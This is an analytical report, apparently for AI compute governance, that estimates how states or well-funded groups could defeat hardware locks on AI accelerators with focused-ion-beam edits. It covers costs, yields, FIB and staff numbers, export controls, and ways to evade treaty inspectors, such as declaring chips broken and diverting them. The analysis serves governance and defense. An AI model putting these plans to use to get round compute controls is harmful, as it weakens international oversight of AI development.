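His own inputs add up to somewhat more than $1,000. At the University of Washington staff rate he quoted, a day's preparation would cost $1,320, and an hour on the FIB with an operator would add $265 to $515. The total could fall below $1,000 if technicians prepared several chips together or earned less than that rate. The difference is small compared with the cost of destroyed chips.

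The larger problem is that the estimate leaves out how many chips survive. When someone objected that the RP2350 attack only read data, Happel agreed, but said that modifications use the same machine and that his cost estimate still seemed accurate. The machine may well be the same, but the RP2350 figures are for preparation that destroys the chip. Preparing an accelerator so that it still works could take longer.

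Happel also has a commercial interest, since enclosures are more attractive if tampering is cheap. His estimate could still be right, and he works on the problem professionally. He called modifying an H100's logic the most advanced invasive attack he could think of, and expected simpler attacks to exist.

Another commenter thought bulk edits would be "completely infeasible" for 10,000 or more chips, but said this view rested on general principle rather than specific knowledge. An accelerator has more than 80 billion transistors, so a designer could place many copies of the lock around the chip. The attacker would have to modify many connections several layers deep without damaging the layers above. The chips would then have to run for weeks in a data centre without further attention. Happel replied that a laboratory could avoid the upper layers by coming in from the other side of the silicon.

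The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Happel's is for one edit and the commenter had many edits in mind. If one edit per chip were enough, 10,000 chips would need 10,000 hours of FIB time on Happel's figures, which ten FIBs could provide in about eight weeks. Fifty technicians could do the preparation in 200 working days, before allowing for chips that break. If each chip needed a thousand edits of an hour each, a single chip would occupy a FIB for more than eight weeks, and the commenter would clearly be right.

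*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, takes a position similar to the commenter's. It accepts that states can edit and probe individual chips, but calls doing so to thousands of them "economically implausible", without giving a calculation. If work on each chip cost $2,000, unlocking a $30,000 chip would cost more than buying another only if fewer than about 53% of chips survived the work. The claim could therefore be true if the lock needs many edits or the process ruins most chips, but the cost of laboratory time alone doesn't support it.

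Happel said he was mentoring a research project to calculate more accurate numbers and expected to release the results in two to three months. Copies of jonathan h's comments existed by May 2025. His profile listed no such study in February 2026, and it does not appear to have come out since.

### Can a FIB edit the newest chips?

Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing process a node and name it after a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Smaller features should be harder to edit. Petrie (2025) argued in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that accelerators at nodes below 7 nm have features too small for most common FIBs, such as those with gallium beams, to resolve.

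But a node's name no longer describes the size of any feature. Happel put the spacing between neighbouring wires on the H100 at 24 nm and the spacing between transistor gates at 48 nm. He thought that gallium FIBs could make edits down to about 7 nm, and that helium FIBs, which cost three to five times as much, could reach 1 to 2 nm.

His figures for the H100 are unreliable. He took the smallest feature size, 9 to 12 nm, from the chatbot Claude, and he placed the H100 on a 3 nm process. Nvidia says the chip uses TSMC's 4N process, which belongs to the 5 nm family and has slightly wider spacing than a 3 nm process. This correction slightly strengthens his argument, because wider spacing makes editing easier.

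A FIB can also image finer detail than it can build. Anderson gives FIBs a useful resolution under 10 nm, but says they deposit new material with a precision of only a few tens of nanometres. EAG says the smallest hole its equipment can make is 100 nm across, about four times the 24 nm spacing that Happel quoted. EAG still claims that its engineers can work at any node if they can find an area with enough clearance. The older note gives the same 100 nm, so the figure may have been out of date by 2020.

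The condition about clearance matters a great deal for a lock, because an attacker has to work where the designer put the lock, and the designer could deliberately choose a crowded spot. Someone debugging a chip may be able to make the same correction in several places and can choose the one with the most clearance.

Thermo Fisher makes a stronger claim for its newest circuit-edit machine, the Centrios HX, which it says can precisely edit today's leading-edge devices. A Thermo Fisher webinar extends the claim to gate-all-around transistors, a newer design than the one in the H100. A chip designer has also endorsed the approach. *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow*, a talk by Haimson that Thermo Fisher hosts, presents work on advanced nodes at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the company's AI accelerators.

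Petrie's claim and Thermo Fisher's are compatible, because Petrie wrote about the most common FIBs and Thermo Fisher wrote about its latest one. Together, the claims suggest that a state could edit current accelerators but would need better machines than many laboratories own. The $200-an-hour university FIB in the RP2350 estimates might not be good enough.

Progress in chip manufacturing has made edits more likely to damage the chip. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) describes how chips went from 22 nm in 2012 to the 3 nm node around 2023, and notes the need for gentler beams. The H100's transistors are FinFETs, which have a raised fin of silicon, and Thermo Fisher says that their thinner insulating layers make it easier for an edit to change how they perform. Wong told Akerson in *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs* (2022) that gate-all-around chips pack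 transistors more densely and bury them deeper, which makes them harder to reach and easier to damage.

Manufacturers are starting to put the power wires on the back of the chip, which may help defenders more. Thermo Fisher warns that analysts will no longer be able to thin the back of such chips, because that would destroy the power connections. Happel expected this change to make attacks harder in two to six years.

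Specialists are still adapting to these chips. The chair of a late 2025 session with more than 100 participants listed gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back of the chip among the current problems in failure analysis, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Nanoprobing and Scanning Probe Microscopy User Group* (2026). Thermo Fisher, which sells equipment for this work, argues that the same changes have made electron-beam probing necessary. It has a commercial reason to stress both how difficult the newest chips are and how well its machines handle them.

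### Why accelerators are harder

Most of the public evidence on physical attacks comes from small chips. Anderson says smartcards contain up to 25 square millimetres of silicon. The H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of those smartcard chips and almost 150 times that of the RP2350. A laboratory making one edit might have to thin only a small part of the H100's processor. If the edits were spread across the chip, technicians would have to prepare a much larger area evenly and would have more chances to crack it.

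The package is also more complicated. Several stacks of memory sit beside the H100's processor on a shared silicon base, which carries the thousands of connections between them. Newer accelerators often have two or more processor chips on the same base. Damage to a memory stack or the base can ruin the whole accelerator even if the edit was perfect, and replacing a stack would itself be difficult.

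Researchers have done little work on physically attacking packages like this. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that most, if not all, of the recent physical attacks on language-model systems involved ordinary single chips, but says future attacks on systems built from several chips are equally realistic. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), nobody has yet extensively tested existing tamper protections on the kinds of chips that train AI.

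Heat is probably the biggest difference. A microcontroller uses so little power that it needs no cooler. The most powerful version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, and some newer accelerators draw more than a kilowatt. Spread over the H100's processor, 700 watts would be about 86 watts per square centimetre, while a 2,000-watt kitchen hotplate 18 centimetres across produces about 8. Some of the H100's power goes to the memory and other parts, but the processor still gives off several times as much heat per square centimetre as the hotplate.

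Silicon carries heat sideways, away from the busiest parts of the chip. If technicians thin it or leave a cavity in it, some transistors will run hotter than the designer intended. The cooler also has to press firmly and evenly on the chip, which is difficult if the surface is no longer flat. Each time the chip heats up and cools down, the silicon, the solder and the package expand and contract by different amounts, which can make a small crack left by the laboratory work grow.

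The attacker could reduce the stress on edited chips by running them more slowly, which might extend their lives considerably. A state with thousands of otherwise useless chips would probably accept a 20% loss of speed to keep them working. The commenter who thought bulk edits infeasible asked for chips that run for weeks. But training frontier models can take months, and a state would presumably want to use the chips more than once.

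### Low, middle and high values

The table gives values for an accelerator whose lock a laboratory can defeat with a single edit. Figures marked "reported" come from people who did comparable work, usually on a much simpler chip, and nearly all the others are guesses.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of identification phase | 2 weeks | 6 months | 5 years | Low value reported for the RP2350 by Zonenberg and colleagues; others are guesses |
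| Accelerators destroyed during identification | 5 | 50 | 500 | Guesses |
| Technician hours to prepare one chip | 2 | 8 | 24 | Middle value reported for the RP2350, which did not survive; others are guesses |
| FIB hours for one edit | 0.5 | 3 | 12 | Guesses; Happel estimated under one hour and EAG Laboratories report "hours" |
| FIB hours to read one key | 2 | 4 | 24 | Low and middle values based on "a few hours" for the RP2350; high value is a guess |
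| Test-bench hours per chip | 4 | 24 | 168 | Guesses |
| Chips that survive preparation | 70% | 90% | 99% | Guesses |
| Chips that survive the edit | 50% | 80% | 98% | Guesses; Akerson rules out only 100% |
| Chips that survive reassembly and testing | 70% | 90% | 98% | Guesses |
| Edited chips that fail in service each week | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Guesses |
| Hourly price of a FIB | $100 | $365 | $600 | Published rental prices; the low one excludes an operator |

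The three middle survival rates for laboratory work give a yield of 65%, the low rates about 25%, and the high rates about 95%. The middle yield is close to the 63% in the worked example, but both figures rest on guesses, so their agreement isn't evidence for either.

If staff cost $165 an hour and an accelerator is worth $30,000, the middle values for time, prices and survival rates give a cost of about $20,000 per unlocked chip. The cost would be about $2,000 with the shortest times, lowest prices and highest survival rates, and about $138,000 with the opposite assumptions. These figures exclude the costs of identification, test benches and chips that fail later.

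As in the worked example, the survival rates affect the cost most. With the other inputs held at their middle values, changing the survival rates moves the cost between $4,100 and $102,000, while changing both the hours and the prices moves it between $17,000 and $34,000.

Even a small trial would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of FIB time. If a laboratory edited 40 accelerators and 30 still worked, the true yield would probably be between 60% and 86%, and the cost per unlocked chip between about $8,000 and $24,000. The laboratory would then have to run the working chips for several months to find out how long they last.

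## How many instruments and specialists could a state use?

For a given time per chip and survival rate, a laboratory's output depends on how many people and machines it has. At the middle values for an accelerator that needs one edit, a technician who spends 35 hours a week preparing chips can prepare enough to yield 2.8 unlocked chips a week. An operator who spends the same time at a FIB can edit enough to yield 8.4, and a FIB that runs 120 hours a week can edit enough to yield 29.

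China is the obvious state to use for an estimate, because US export controls target it and it has a large chip industry. Few public figures exist on FIBs there, and most cover general-purpose instruments that may not be able to edit a current accelerator.

### Ordinary FIBs and circuit-edit machines

FIBs are usually combined with an electron microscope, and most belong to laboratories that cut and image samples of all kinds. QYResearch's *FIB-SEM System* (2025) estimates worldwide sales of these combined instruments at $626 million in 2024, with materials science accounting for about 40%. Thermo Fisher, Hitachi and Zeiss are the main makers, and the top three have more than 85% of the market.

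Circuit-edit machines are a niche product. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor circuit edit and circuit prototyping* describes two models, the standard Centrios for "established process nodes" and the Centrios HX for the most advanced edits. The HX can resolve details of 2.5 nm, compared with 3.5 nm for the standard model, and does so with a much weaker beam, which damages the circuit less. A Thermo Fisher executive told R&D World that the HX can also cut openings in the buried metal that will block access to the transistors in coming generations of chips.

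A state could therefore own hundreds of FIBs but have only a handful suitable for a current accelerator, unless the lock were in an uncrowded part of the chip.

### Prices, deliveries and numbers

Thermo Fisher's product page lists no price for either Centrios, but US government contracts show what ordinary FIBs cost. The National Institute of Standards and Technology agreed in March 2026 to pay $4.49 million for one, according to HigherGov, a contract database. BidPulsar names the seller as FEI Company, which belongs to Thermo Fisher. The contract could run until 2032, so the price may include years of maintenance. In September 2025, a US health institute ordered a different type of FIB from FEI for up to $1.8 million (also according to HigherGov). A leading-edge circuit-edit machine probably costs at least as much as the more expensive of these, so $5 million seems a reasonable assumption.

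At that price, 40 machines would cost $200 million. China spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, so money is very unlikely to be the limit.

Delivery time is harder to estimate. The health institute's contract lasts four months and the standards institute's current term is one year, but a contract period is only a loose guide to when a machine arrives. An equipment page from Westlake University in China, *聚焦等离子束-电子束双束电镜系统*, lists a Thermo Fisher FIB that left the factory in October 2024 and entered service in March 2025. Those five months don't include the time to build the machine, so six to twelve months from order to regular use is a plausible guess for an ordinary FIB. A new circuit-edit machine could easily take longer.

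There appears to be no public count of the circuit-edit machines in use. Sales figures allow a rough guess, though estimates of the total market vary widely. DIResearch's *Global Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) puts the whole FIB market at $431 million in 2025, while GII's *Focused Ion Beam Market* puts it at $1.6 billion. Makers would sell about four circuit-edit machines a year if these made up 5% of the smaller figure, and about 32 if they made up 10% of the larger one. Ten years of sales at those rates would leave between 40 and 320 machines worldwide.

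China's share is also uncertain. GII's *FIB-SEM Systems* forecasts that the Chinese market for combined instruments will grow 3.9% a year to reach $123.6 million in 2030. That implies about $98 million in 2024, or roughly 16% of QYResearch's world total. With the same share of circuit-edit machines, China would have between 7 and 50, most of them probably models for older chips.

Ordinary FIBs are much more common. At $2 million each, $98 million a year buys about 50, so China may have acquired around 500 in the past decade. If an ordinary FIB could make the edits needed to defeat a lock, a state would have plenty of machines.

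### Could export controls keep the machines out?

It is unclear which US export-control entry, if any, covers a circuit-edit FIB. In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added controls on semiconductor and other equipment. Exporters need a licence to send these items to any country, except certain countries that have equivalent controls.

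*Classification Details*, an online copy of the control list, includes an entry in this series for electron microscopes that are designed for imaging chips and can position a chip very precisely and join many images together. Such a microscope would help a team reconstruct an accelerator's layout during the identification phase, but it cannot edit a chip. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories* reproduces another entry that mentions focused ion beams by name, but that entry covers equipment for making masks, the stencils used to print chips.

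A circuit-edit FIB might instead come under one of the broad entries for other chipmaking or test equipment in *Group A — Systems, Equipment & Components*. If no entry covers it, it goes into a residual class for everything the list omits, according to the eCFR, the official online text of the regulations. Goods in that class usually need no licence unless the buyer, destination or use is restricted. A state laboratory with military links might be a restricted buyer, although a university or an ordinary chip company could perhaps order the machine and pass it on.

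The FIB at Westlake shows that ordinary machines still reached China after the September 2024 rule, but it is little evidence of whether a seller could ship a Centrios HX there today.

Chinese manufacturers don't yet seem able to fill the gap. None of the six makers that QYResearch profiles is Chinese, and the firm says Chinese companies still need to improve their ion sources and software to win the high-end market. It also says China's five-year plan supports domestic production of electron microscopes. With several years to prepare, a state might get a usable machine from that support, particularly since a machine that only has to repeat one edit could be less versatile than a commercial one.

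Ion sources would be a problem even for a state with good machines. A data sheet from Thermo Fisher (2020) gives the source in the standard Centrios a lifetime of 1,000 hours. A machine running 120 hours a week would need a new source about every eight weeks, and 40 such machines would need about 250 a year. If foreign suppliers stopped selling sources, the state would have to rely on its stockpile or make its own.

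### Where would the operators come from?

A FIB that runs 120 hours a week needs three to four operators working 35 productive hours each. China has roughly 20 to 150 people who already do circuit editing if its 7 to 50 circuit-edit machines have three operators each. The 500 or so ordinary FIBs might have another 1,500 regular users, many of whom could retrain for circuit editing. Both totals are guesses that depend on guesses about the number of machines.

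These people work for chip designers, factories, universities and companies that analyse faulty chips for others. One such company is Wintech Nano (胜科纳米) in Suzhou. It has been listed on the Shanghai stock exchange since March 2025 and specialises in failure, materials and reliability analysis, according to the notes to its accounts (*财务报表附注*, 2026). A state could hire staff from such a company or order it to do the work.

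Thermo Fisher says circuit editing can be especially difficult for newcomers. In ordinary circuit-editing work, an operator has to plan a new edit for almost every job, and learning to do that might take one or two years. Someone who already uses a FIB and only has to repeat one well-documented edit could perhaps be ready in three to six months. Trainees could practise on accelerators the laboratory had already ruined, so training would mainly take up machine time. If each of 100 trainees needed 130 hours, training would occupy ten FIBs for about 11 weeks.

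Preparation technicians should be easier to find than FIB operators. Failure-analysis laboratories routinely open packages and thin chips, and the equipment for this work is cheaper than a FIB. However, a laboratory needs about three technicians for each operator, because preparation takes eight hours per chip and the edit takes only three.

Taking operators and machines away from chip companies could cost much more than the operators' wages. Designers use circuit edits to check a correction before they order new wafers, which cost $5 million to $10 million a batch by EAG's figures. If losing ten machines led to one more failed batch a week across the country, this would cost $260 million to $520 million a year, plus the delays. The real cost might be lower, because companies would save the remaining machines for their most important chips. A state in a hurry to get AI compute might well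 accept the cost, but it would be harming the industry that could one day supply replacements for the locked chips.

### Three scenarios

The table combines these guesses with the middle values for hours and survival. It assumes one edit per chip, a method that already works, 35 productive hours a week from each technician and operator, and enough test benches.

| | One existing laboratory | National programme after a year | Build-up over about four years |
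|---|---|---|---|
| FIBs able to edit the chip | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| FIB operators | 4 | 25 | 140 |
| Preparation technicians | 10 | 100 | 450 |
| Shifts on the FIBs | Two, on weekdays | Two, on most days | Three, nearly all week |
| Test benches needed | 5 | 34 | 183 |
| Locked chips started each week | 44 | 324 | 1,778 |
| **Unlocked chips each week** | **28** | **210** | **1,150** |
| What runs out first | Technicians | Operators | FIBs |

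Technicians limit output in the existing laboratory because a circuit-edit laboratory normally handles a few prototypes at a time and doesn't need a large preparation team. Its two FIBs could unlock 58 chips a week if there were enough prepared chips and operators. Hiring ten more technicians would quickly raise output from 28 chips a week to 34, the most that the four operators could handle.

The national programme has had a year to solve the technician problem. It has taken about 15 experienced operators and ten suitable FIBs from industry and research institutes. Those FIBs may be most of the suitable ones in the country. Another ten operators have trained for this one edit. Together, these 25 or so operators can run each machine for about 88 hours a week. With ten more operators, the programme could unlock about 280 chips a week, close to the most that its technicians and FIBs could support.

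Over four years, training is no longer much of an obstacle, but machines are scarce. Forty leading-edge FIBs could be more than a year's worldwide sales of circuit-edit machines of every kind. If foreign companies refused to sell the state any more, it would have only its original ten, and output would level off at about 290 chips a week however many people it trained.

These outputs depend at least as much on the hours and survival rates as on the size of the workforce. With the longest times and lowest survival rates estimated for a single edit, the existing laboratory would unlock about four chips a week, the national programme 26 and the four-year build-up 140. With the shortest times and highest survival rates, they would unlock about 170, 1,700 and 7,500 a week. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but even a narrower range would be wide.

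The scenarios would also change greatly if ordinary FIBs were good enough. A state that took control of 100 of China's estimated 500 could have enough machine time to unlock 2,900 chips a week. It would then need about 340 operators and more than 1,000 technicians, so staffing would become the limit.

### How much can a state do in secret?

Petrie and Aarne's covert state has hundreds of specialists, enough for either of the two larger scenarios. They point out that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees. The existing laboratory, with 14 operators and technicians, could probably keep its work at least as secret as Volkswagen did. But the four-year build-up would have about 600 people, as well as 40 unusual machines that the manufacturer might expect to service.

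Inspectors are likely to be a tighter limit than staff. Suppose a treaty covers a declared fleet of 100,000 chips, around the number that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers typical for a frontier AI developer. Inspectors examine 300 chips a year at random and always recognise an altered one. If the state puts *m* altered chips back into the data centre, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is approximately:

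*(1 − m/100,000)*^300

To keep the risk of discovery below 5% a year, the state could have only 17 altered chips in the fleet. If it accepted a 50% risk, it could have about 230. These numbers rise tenfold if inspectors recognise only one altered chip in ten.

The state could instead claim that chips had broken and move them to a secret data centre. If inspectors accepted that 1% of the fleet failed each year, the state could divert 1,000 chips a year. At a yield of 65%, it would get about 650 unlocked chips, or 12 a week. The existing laboratory could handle more than twice that many, so expanding it would not increase the total. With a 5% failure rate, the state would get 62 a week, still far fewer than the national programme could unlock. Inspectors could reduce these numbers further by asking to see the broken chips, although the state could show them some that the laboratory had ruined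 while trying to unlock them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this hardware should be required to show evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than to be unbreakable. The arithmetic supports this standard for a state that fears discovery. Such a state would unlock few chips, even if its laboratory could defeat the lock easily, as long as inspectors could count the fleet and recognise altered chips.

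A state that smuggled its accelerators past export controls has no treaty inspectors to satisfy, because nobody has declared the chips. It still has a reason to be discreet, because if news of a large unlocking programme got out, suppliers might stop selling it FIBs or the United States might tighten controls on chips. But it can use all its capacity, and its output could be close to that of an open programme.

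Petrie and Aarne also mention that a covert state could avoid laboratory work by planting a subtle weakness in the governed hardware in advance, if it helps to design or manufacture that hardware, as a treaty partner might. Its hundreds of specialists might be more useful for this than for work at a FIB.

### What changes when a state stops hiding?

A state that openly breaks the rules can requisition machines, work on its whole fleet and ignore inspectors. But the thousands of experts in Petrie and Aarne's scenario would be searching for flaws, and they could not all work on exploiting them without many more machines. At the ratio of staff to FIBs in the four-year scenario, 2,000 specialists would need about 135 leading-edge FIBs, which could be more than the world's stock of circuit-edit machines.

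Open defiance would also make the machines harder to get and maintain. Thermo Fisher, Hitachi and Zeiss are based in the United States, Japan and Germany, whose governments could stop sales, repairs and supplies of ion sources. A state might therefore do best to buy machines, spare parts and ion sources quietly for several years, train its operators on other work, and break the rules only when it was ready. It would then begin open defiance at the weekly output of the four-year build-up. A state that acted on impulse would start with one or two existing laboratories and might take at least a year to reach 210 chips a week.

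### A private project with $1 billion

In the paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie treats a nation-state as the more ambitious threat to defend against. The paper's main adversary is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

Such a project could afford the national programme's laboratory. Ten FIBs would cost about $50 million, and 125 operators and technicians at $200,000 a year each would cost another $50 million over two years. At a yield of 65%, the project would need about 15,400 locked chips to get 10,000 working ones. At $30,000 each, the locked chips would cost about $460 million. The total of about $560 million would leave a lot for buildings, research and mistakes. At 210 chips a week, the laboratory would produce the 10,000 in about 11 months.

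A non-state group would have difficulty finding people and machines. Unlike a state, it couldn't order companies to hand over their operators, and so few operators are experienced that several leaving their jobs at once might attract attention. The group would also have to buy ten specialised machines from one of a few manufacturers without anyone asking what they were for.

The estimates above assume that one edit can defeat the lock. Petrie's design puts up to 10,000 security blocks in each chip and requires an attacker to disable most of them. At three hours an edit, 5,000 edits would take ten FIBs about 12 weeks for a single chip, or forty FIBs about three weeks, even if no edit failed. Neither the private project nor a state at the scale of the four-year build-up could unlock a useful number of such chips with FIBs unless it found a way to avoid making the edits one at a time.

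## What rates have workshops reached on graphics cards, phones and consoles?

Nobody appears to have edited the silicon of thousands of accelerators, so the estimates for a state laboratory cannot be checked against real output. However, workshops and police laboratories already do other skilled work on large numbers of individual devices, and their experience gives some idea of how fast such work can grow and what limits it.

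Most of these workshops do board-level work, in which a technician removes, replaces or rewires parts on a circuit board but leaves the inside of each chip alone. Editing or probing an accelerator is die-level work, done on the piece of silicon (the die) inside the chip's package.

### Rebuilding graphics cards

In late 2023, Chinese factories began turning Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, into AI hardware, just after the United States stopped Nvidia from selling it to China. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relayed a visitor's account of workers who moved the card's graphics processor and memory to a different circuit board.

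The best output figure comes from a factory manager who told the Financial Times that his workers took apart more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024). That is about 900 a week. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* gives about 1,000 for November, so the factory quadrupled its output in a month. The figures depend on one manager's word, and they count cards taken apart, which may be more than the number successfully rebuilt.

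In Gamers Nexus' 2025 film *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, technicians at a Chinese repair shop took about two hours to move a 4090's processor to a new board and double the card's memory. The owner called moving the processor the easy part. The shop claimed a 99% success rate, but a remark in the film suggests that rebuilt cards often don't start at the first attempt, so the 99% may include some that needed further repair.

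At two hours a card, a technician with 35 productive hours a week could rebuild 17 cards a week. At that rate, the factory would have needed just over 50 technicians to rebuild its 900 cards a week. It may have needed fewer, because technicians spend much of the two hours waiting for parts to heat or cool and could work on several cards at once.

By July 2025, a company in Shenzhen was converting the newer RTX 5090 on a production line, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China*. Machines placed the small components and soldered the boards. Workers tested every card before taking it apart and discarded the faulty ones, which would make the line's success rate look better. They also tested each finished card for 24 hours. At 900 cards a week, this test would need room for about 130 cards at a time, or 17 servers with eight cards each.

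The materials are cheap too. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB to 48GB AI card* describes a ready-made kit for the conversion; the extra memory is sold separately. The repair shop in the film buys its replacement boards from ordinary online sellers.

Labour doesn't seem to have limited any of these businesses. The factory's customers were rushing to stock up as export controls tightened, and the repair shop received orders for 10 or 20 rebuilt cards at a time. The shop's staff did say that Nvidia sometimes uses firmware to block a modification.

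### Repairing banned accelerators

Some workshops already handle the kind of chip that a lock would govern. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in 2022, but about a dozen companies there repair them, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace these chips in China. It told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter", though the repair companies' customers evidently do so.

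Reuters reported that one company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, or about 115 a week. Its owners had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before they started on AI chips in late 2024, so they reached this rate in less than a year. A second company rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025, and by July it could repair up to 200 a month. Reuters gave no staff numbers or failure rates for either company, and the "up to" figures probably describe good months rather than average ones.

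TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips end up in these obscure Chinese repair shops* extrapolates from these figures to the whole trade. If all twelve companies matched the largest, they would repair 72,000 chips a year. The two companies that gave figures repair at most 8,400 a year between them.

The number of broken chips probably limits output more than the number of technicians does. People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, 500 repairs a month would maintain a fleet of 12,000 to 30,000 chips. A state with unlocked chips could use the same workshops to fix some that failed in service, provided the fault was outside the silicon.

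The larger company also has space for 256 servers, where it tests repaired chips in conditions like those of a customer's data centre. With eight GPUs in each server, the full room would hold 2,048. That is enough to test every chip for four months at 500 repairs a month, though the company presumably tests them for much less time. If a small private business can afford such a room, a shortage of test benches should not delay a state for long.

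The company charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. At the middle values for a single edit, laboratory time would cost about $2,400 per accelerator, so a repair and an edit might cost roughly the same. But the repairs range from broken fans to memory faults, so some take much less skill than others.

### Opening locked phones

Police laboratories have a harder target, because phone makers design their products to keep out anyone without the passcode. The New Indian Express' *Kerala Forensic lab overburdened, case backlog crosses 10k* describes a laboratory in Kerala, India, that examined more than 1,000 phones, laptops and other devices in September. It has 201 authorised posts, though some may be for work on other kinds of evidence. Staff work up to 12 hours a day, six days a week, but complete only 2,500 to 3,000 of the nearly 8,000 cases they receive each year. People familiar with the laboratory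 mainly blame a shortage of staff.

Britain has had similar queues for years. The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found more than 25,000 devices waiting in 2022, in its report *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*. A House of Lords committee recently put the backlog at over 20,000 and said it had not shrunk in years, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. The policing minister told the committee that the government did not know how many delays there were, so these totals may be rough.

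A backlog is poor evidence of how fast a laboratory works. The Police Service of Northern Ireland had 1,043 devices waiting in May 2025, according to its *Phones seized for examination* (2025), and Computer Weekly found 1,349 waiting at Greater Manchester Police. At its September rate, the Kerala laboratory could examine either number of devices in about six weeks, but it has a backlog of more than 10,000 cases because devices arrive faster than it can examine them.

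Waiting times can be just as misleading. Arkansas State Crime Laboratory's *ASCL Boosts Digital Forensics Capacity, Cuts Wait Times* (2026) reports that the average wait for a phone fell from 667 days in 2023 to about 70 in 2026. The laboratory credits a reorganisation of its work and one extra examiner, who started in July 2024. It almost certainly did not become nine times as productive, because a small increase in output can turn a growing queue into a shrinking one. If 50 phones arrive each month and the staff can examine 48, the queue grows by two a month. With an extra examiner who can handle eight, it shrinks by six a month until the wait is short. A state laboratory that began with thousands of locked chips would benefit much less from one more technician, because its progress would depend on how many chips it finished each week.

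Much of the delay also comes after the phone is unlocked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Smartphones Now Involved in Nearly Every Police Investigation* reports on a survey of 1,200 police practitioners by Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting data from phones. Devices arrived locked in 56% of cases, but 68% of respondents said their biggest challenge was the time it takes to review evidence. A laboratory unlocking accelerators would have no messages or photographs to review, so police output probably underestimates how many devices a team of the same size could unlock.

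The more relevant lesson from phones may be that some don't open at all. The Kerala laboratory easily decrypts Chinese-made devices but struggles with the latest Apple and Samsung phones, and new models sometimes make its tools obsolete. Hiring more examiners would not help much with a phone that nobody knows how to open, because the laboratory would be back in the identification phase, waiting for someone to find a new method.

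### Modifying game consoles

Game consoles also resemble governed chips in that the manufacturer tries to stop the owner from running unapproved software, and anyone who defeats the protection has to hand back a working machine. For decades, repair shops and hobbyists have charged customers to solder a modification chip to the console's circuit board.

Installers rarely publish their output or how many consoles they ruin. A reasonable guess is that an experienced installer takes one to two hours per console, which would allow 17 to 35 a week. The tools are cheap and installers buy the modification chip ready-made, so a small team does the identification work once and many installers can use the result without understanding how it works. A state could divide the labour the same way, with a few experts developing the method and ordinary technicians applying it.

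Early units of Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, had a flaw in their permanent startup code that let owners run unapproved software without opening the console. Nintendo could not fix the flaw in consoles it had already sold, but it did fix it in later ones. Owners of those later consoles generally had to pay for a modification chip, which had to be installed in each console separately but required only soldering.

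Demand and the law probably limit console modification more than skill does. Manufacturers have sued sellers of modification chips, and some countries have prosecuted these sellers, which discourages anyone from building a large business. A state modifying its own AI chips would not face these legal risks.

### Why board-level work grows faster

The table compares these cases with the national programme described earlier, which would have ten suitable FIBs. The programme's figures are estimates for a lock that needs one edit per chip.

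| Work | Staff | Hours per device | Devices a week | Success rate | Probable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding graphics cards | Unknown; about 50 at two hours a card | 2, at a different shop | 900 | 99% claimed, at a different shop | Supply of cards and demand |
| Repairing AI chips | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 115 | Unknown | Supply of broken chips |
| Examining phones and other devices in Kerala | 201 posts, perhaps not all for this work | Unknown | 230 | Unknown; newest phones are difficult | Staff |
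| Modifying consoles | Often one person | 1–2 (guess) | 17–35 per installer (guess) | Unknown | Demand and the law |
| Editing accelerators (estimate) | 125 | 11 | 210 | 65% | Operators, then technicians and FIBs |

The national programme would unlock fewer than two chips a week per employee, while a technician rebuilding graphics cards could finish about 17. Hiring more people might not quickly make up this tenfold difference, because a state could wait a year or more for a few extra FIBs. The graphics card factory, by contrast, quadrupled its output in a month.

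A board-level workshop can expand by adding benches. If defeating a lock took two hours of soldering, 50 technicians could unlock 10,000 accelerators in about 11 weeks, and 500 technicians could unlock 100,000 in the same time. Finding 500 technicians should not be difficult in a country whose electronics factories employ millions of people. If technicians can defeat a lock at board level, the time each unlock takes therefore gives little protection, however large the fleet is.

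Board-level work would probably also ruin fewer chips. If each accelerator is worth $30,000, destroyed chips add about $16,000 to the cost of each unlocked one at a 65% yield, and about $300 at a 99% yield. Even if the workshops exaggerate and the true yield is 90%, the added cost would be about $3,300.

### Chips designed to resist their owners

These workshops may have an easier task than an attacker would, because Nvidia did not design the 4090 to stop working when someone moves its processor to another board. The technicians only had to avoid damaging the processor. When Nvidia blocks a modification through firmware, better soldering may not help. The rates for graphics cards would apply to a governed chip only if someone had already found a way around its lock that required only board-level work.

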